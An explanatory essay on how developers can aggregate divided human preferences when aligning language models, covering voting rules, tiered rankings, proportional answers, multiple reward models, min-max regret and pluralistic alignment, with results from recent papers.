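In population 1, nobody ranks a first, so instant runoff eliminates it immediately. It eliminates d next, and d's supporters move to b, which wins with 65%. In population 2, half the people rank a first. Instant runoff eliminates c, whose supporters move to a, and a wins with 60%.

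In population 1, 40% of people like b best and nobody likes a best, but 60% prefer a to b, so it is debatable whether b is the better choice. A developer who wants the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative should choose a, and needs only pairwise votes to find it. One who instead wants an answer that many people like best needs to know people's first choices.

Pairwise votes aren't enough for the second aim. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) proves that plurality and instant runoff can't in general be computed from questions that each cover fewer than all the options, however many questions are asked. With four answers, linking each person's votes on all six pairs gets around this, provided that person's preferences are transitive. Either way, people have to consider every option, which is feasible for four written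 answers or a few candidate models but not for everything a language model might write.

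## When should the result keep more than one ranking?

Suppose half of a population ranks three answers abc and the other half ranks them cba. The two camps disagree on every pair, so any single order a developer publishes overrules one of them on each pair, whatever aggregation rule produced it. Publishing abc overrules the second camp on all three pairs. A compromise such as bac overrules the first camp on one pair and the second camp on two.

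Training can make the loss of minority preferences worse. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a model trained purely to maximise reward will always give the first. If 2% of people then switch to the second, a model trained the same way on the new preferences will always give that one.

Still, a single ranking is sometimes right. An election for one seat has to produce one winner, and a company's customer-service bot can't apply two refund policies. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) mentions customer support as a setting where varied answers may be undesirable.

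Some minority views are mistaken. If 30% of annotators prefer an answer that cites a made-up pilot scheme, the developer should correct the answer rather than preserve the preference. Other views are harmful, including some popular ones, and a model that copied public opinion would often repeat the popular ones.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues worry in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers and increase polarisation. This is one reason they prefer a handful of models, though a user who only talks to her own camp's model might still be in an echo chamber. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics, but warn that an apparently neutral answer can still frame the question in a biased way.

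These objections apply much more to some disagreements than to others, and a developer has several options besides one ranking for everybody and one model per person.

### Leaving some pairs unordered

The smallest change is to publish an order with gaps. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort items into tiers and make no claim about items in the same tier. The developer sets a dissent limit τ, which must be below 50%. The method then finds the most detailed tiers in which no comparison overrules more than that share of people:

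1. For each pair, draw an arrow from a to b if more than τ of people think a is at least as good as b. The arrow means that b can't go above a.
2. Put two items in the same tier if the arrows lead from each one to the other, directly or through other items.
3. Use the remaining arrows to order the tiers.

For the two opposite camps, every permitted τ puts all three responses in one tier, which seems right. Tiers work less well when 60% of people rank the responses abc and 40% rank them bca. A limit of 40% or more gives the majority's order, abc, and any lower limit gives a single tier, even though everybody prefers b to c. Tiers can't rank b above c without also ranking a against at least one of them. Putting a in the same tier as b would rank it above c, which 40% oppose, and putting it in the same tier as c would rank it below b, which 60% oppose. A developer who wants to keep the unanimous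 preference would have to report it separately.

Under the Borda count, deleting a response can reverse the order of two others. Tiers avoid this problem. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that adding a response can merge tiers but never reverse their order.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets, including sports and college rankings. Only one, 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, produced a complete order, and that required a dissent limit of 48%. From five rankings of 20 American law schools, each standard method produced a single winner, while the most detailed tiers put Stanford and Yale together at the top. When the researchers randomly dropped 10% of the preferences in each dataset, none of the tiers' comparisons reversed, whereas up to 4.8% of Borda's did. The tiers are more stable partly because they make fewer comparisons.

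They also used the method to combine five people's judgments of whether 350 chatbot conversations were toxic, and trained a classifier on the result. Its average error rate against the judgments of 118 other people was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for a classifier trained on Borda labels and 50% for guessing. The 4.6-point gap between the two classifiers could depend a lot on which five people supplied the training labels.

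The method needs only votes on each pair, with ties recorded, but nearly every annotator must vote on each pair. It treats a missing answer as a tie to be safe, so sparse data like Arena's would produce a single tier.

### A place near the top for each large minority

A single leaderboard can represent users with different favourites. Haghtalab and colleagues argue for representing large minorities and formalise this as a condition called local stability. For every k, there should be no model outside the top k that more than 1/k of users prefer to all the models inside it.

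In an example with two camps, 60% rank six responses abcdef and 40% rank them fedcba. The Bradley-Terry order, abcdef, passes the test for the top two because the 40% who prefer f to both a and b are fewer than half. It fails for the top three because the same 40% also prefer f to c, and the limit there is 33%. Moving f up to third place fixes this.

A smaller group's favourite may not appear until further down the ranking. If 10% of users share a favourite, local stability doesn't guarantee it a place until the top 11. For a guaranteed place in the top one, the group's share would have to exceed 100%, so the condition never helps a developer who has to choose a single model.

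The algorithm adapts earlier work on electing committees. To choose k models, it works roughly as follows:

1. Find a lottery over sets of about k/2 models, such that a random user prefers any given model to everything in a randomly drawn set with a probability of at most about 2/k.
2. Pick one set from the lottery. Count a user as satisfied if her favourite in that set is at least as good, in her view, as her favourite in a quarter of the lottery's sets. Choose the set that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied.
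3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat for the rest, halving the number of models each time.
4. Combine the chosen sets.

If a satisfied user prefers an outside model to her chosen set, she must also prefer it to at least a quarter of the lottery's sets. After the first round, at most 4 × 2/k, or 8/k, of users can therefore be satisfied and still prefer the outside model. Each later round chooses half as many models but has at most about a quarter as many users left, so it adds half as much to the bound as the round before. The total is 8/k + 4/k + 2/k + ..., which approaches 16/k.

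To produce a ranking, the researchers run the algorithm for set sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then list the results in order without repeats. This raises the bound to about 64/k. For sets of up to 16 models and for the top 64 places of a ranking, the bound is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing.

The algorithm performs much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on Arena's stored votes, because it chooses each question based on earlier answers. They instead used those votes to simulate 20 groups of users, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Each group's rankings of 20 leading models followed a Mallows model centred on Arena's ranking for that category. When users stayed close to their group's ranking (φ = 0.1), the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated the 1/k limit for the top four and top five. With more variation (φ = 0.5), it did so only for the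 top five. The new rankings never violated the limit.

These groups are types of prompt, so the result shows that one leaderboard can serve users with particular tasks poorly, but not how often this happens to people with particular values.

The method needs somewhat more than k comparisons from each user, and they must be linked to that user, because the algorithm checks whether the same person prefers f to every model in a set. A stronger standard, proportionality for solid coalitions, would give larger groups more places. If just over 40% of users ranked the same two models above all others, both would have to be in the top four. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that when there are more than four models, even asking people to rank every set of four isn't always enough to determine whether a top four meets this standard.

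### Showing answers in proportion to their support

If a system can vary its answers, it could give each response as often as people rank it first. Kim and colleagues call this aim population-proportional alignment. It requires first-choice shares, which pairwise votes don't determine. They give two populations in which a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by two to one:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
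| First choices if a third of people each hold abc, bac and cab | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First choices if two-thirds hold abc and a third hold cba | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Lowest vote share in any pair | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| How often the method gives the response | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The method relies on the third row. Everyone who ranks a response first will vote for it in every pair, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest vote share. Kim and colleagues divide these upper limits by their sum to get the probabilities in the last row. Whichever population is real, each response's probability is at least three-quarters of its share of first choices. But b appears a quarter of the time even if nobody ranks it first.

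Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pairwise votes on M responses can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its proper share. This limit falls as the number of responses grows, and is 10% for 20 responses. A developer who collected full rankings, or just first choices, could match the shares exactly.

Results on real preferences can be better than the worst case. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film at least 49% of its proper share, while standard reward training always recommended one film. The average person preferred the method's proportional recommendations to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. The method can shift gradually towards the majority's favourite, but Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both be proportional and always choose the response that beats every other head to head.

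The results for language models are more mixed. Kim and colleagues used the method to train a small Qwen model on simulated people's favourites among ten colours. The least well-served colour got only 9% of its proper share, but under DPO it got almost nothing. They also simulated two groups that preferred different writing styles, one with 80% of the population and the other with 20%. The method gave each group at least 50% of its proper share, compared with 38% under DPO. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses and classified the trained model's output, which adds noise to these figures.

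Giving answers in proportion to users' preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users want a and 40% want c, always giving a satisfies 60%. Giving each user a random answer in those proportions satisfies 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²), because many users get the answer the other group prefers. The minority still does better, since about 40% of the users who want c now get it, and none did before.

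### Training several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models whose rankings split in the same proportions as people's. Halpern and colleagues call a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of weight on models that rank one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure error as the average squared gap between these shares.

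Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models is enough, and that its size depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt, so they build an approximately calibrated one. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, adjusting how much each model counts after every addition. The data must include several people's votes on each pair of responses, but doesn't need to show which votes came from the same person.

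They tested sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four already had a lower error on new prompts than the minimum possible for a single reward model, and the gains tapered off at about six. That minimum is fairly easy to beat because it assumes that a single reward model only picks a winner for each pair. When annotators split 70–30, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.3², or 0.09. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70% vote share from the gap between two scores, so comparing against those predictions would be more informative.

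A set of reward models can match every vote share and still misrepresent the people who voted. In population Q, all six orders of three responses are equally common. Two equally weighted reward models are perfectly calibrated to it if one ranks the responses abc and the other cba. A developer who trained one language model on each would serve two camps that don't exist, and neither language model would favour b, which a third of people rank first.

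Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs can't guarantee the right first-choice shares, and say that guarantee would require rankings or choices of the best of several. In this example, the set would need to include all six orders to match the first choices too.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This could filter out some extreme views, but it can't separate harmful views from unpopular ones. Suppose the population splits into two exactly opposed camps, and the developer removes any reward model that disagrees with people more than four times as often as the best one does. The reward model for a camp with less than 20% of the population would then be removed, whatever that camp believed.

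### Limiting the largest loss to any group

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, produces a separate language model for each group of annotators. If the developer can't tell which group a new user belongs to, a second step combines these models into one. This step aims to minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much worse the combined model is for a group than the group's own model would be.

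For illustration, suppose two groups value three responses as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 (80% of people) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Value to group 2 (20% of people) | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Average value | 8 | 7.8 | 2 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 3 | 10 |

A developer who maximises average value picks a, and one who minimises the largest regret picks b. Here b looks like a sensible compromise, but the second developer would still pick it if group 2 were 1% of the population. If the grouping step wrongly puts a few odd annotators in a group of their own, they could have as much influence as everyone else.

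Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that lies between these extremes. For a parameter α other than 1, the welfare of a response is:

(average of v^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here v is the value to each person. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and raising it gives more weight to the people who do worst. At α = 0.5, response b wins when group 2 has 20% of the population, but response a wins when group 2 has 1%. All these rules depend on how strong people's preferences are, so strict rankings alone aren't enough.

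In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues use an approximation that takes little compute. They train a model on everyone's choices, measure each group's regret, give more weight to annotators from the groups with high regret, and train again. The table shows the largest regret of any group in each of their two simulated populations, measured on the models' own reward scale.

| | National opinion polls | Personalities |
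|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Choosing among the groups' models at random | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The method reduced the largest regret by 46% relative to ordinary DPO on the polls, but by only 17% on the personalities. Both figures measure regret for the groups that EM-DPO inferred. EM-DPO identified the two opposed personalities poorly, so protecting the inferred groups may not protect the real ones.

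### Which kind of pluralism suits which disagreement?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** one response presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many requests, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

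With Halpern and colleagues' set of models, a system could show every model's answer, use the model that best matches the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to its weight.

None of the three suits disagreement that comes from slips or guessing. If annotators have no preference between two responses, showing users both only gives them more to read.

Overton pluralism suits questions where the evidence is inconclusive or several considerations compete, and where the user has to make up her own mind. One example is whether a basic income would help the economy. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by asking people for their own, grouping similar ones and setting a minimum level of support. They warn that a poorly chosen set of answers could create false balance between strong and weak positions, and suggest stating how much support each has.

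But an Overton answer is itself a candidate response, and some people dislike it. In one of the invented populations for the basic-income prompt, the balanced answer was everyone's second choice. Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so training on preferences may work against this kind of pluralism. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) addresses the problem by combining answers from several models trained for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

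Steerable pluralism suits lasting differences in preference where one user's choice does little harm to others, such as the length or tone of an answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation and adapting a model to a particular culture as steering. The developer needs either a stated preference or several answers from the same person. Guessing preferences from nationality or age risks stereotyping. The developer also still has to decide which perspectives to allow.

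Organisations can differ in this way too. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) argues that a model should be able to adopt each organisation's decision policy. In one domain tested, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the intended process much better than others. Checking only whether a steered model gives the expected answer may therefore not show which values it is applying.

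Distributional pluralism suits tasks about a population, such as testing a survey before sending it out. It can also add variety to creative work. The developer must choose a population and know how often its members would give each answer, so a sample of first choices is more useful than pairwise votes.

Current training may reduce this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared people's answers to multiple-choice surveys with language models' answers before and after alignment training. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match, and it rose for most other models too. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, give a more encouraging explanation for the apparent loss of diversity. They found that aligned models write longer responses, each covering information that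 the original model would have spread over several. A multiple-choice survey can't detect this because each question allows only one answer.

Matching a population's split in preferences is a poor way to decide whether a model should answer a dangerous request. If 60% of annotators prefer a refusal and the model refuses 60% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. People who wanted the model to refuse would get almost none of the protection they wanted, so the developer needs to choose one policy.
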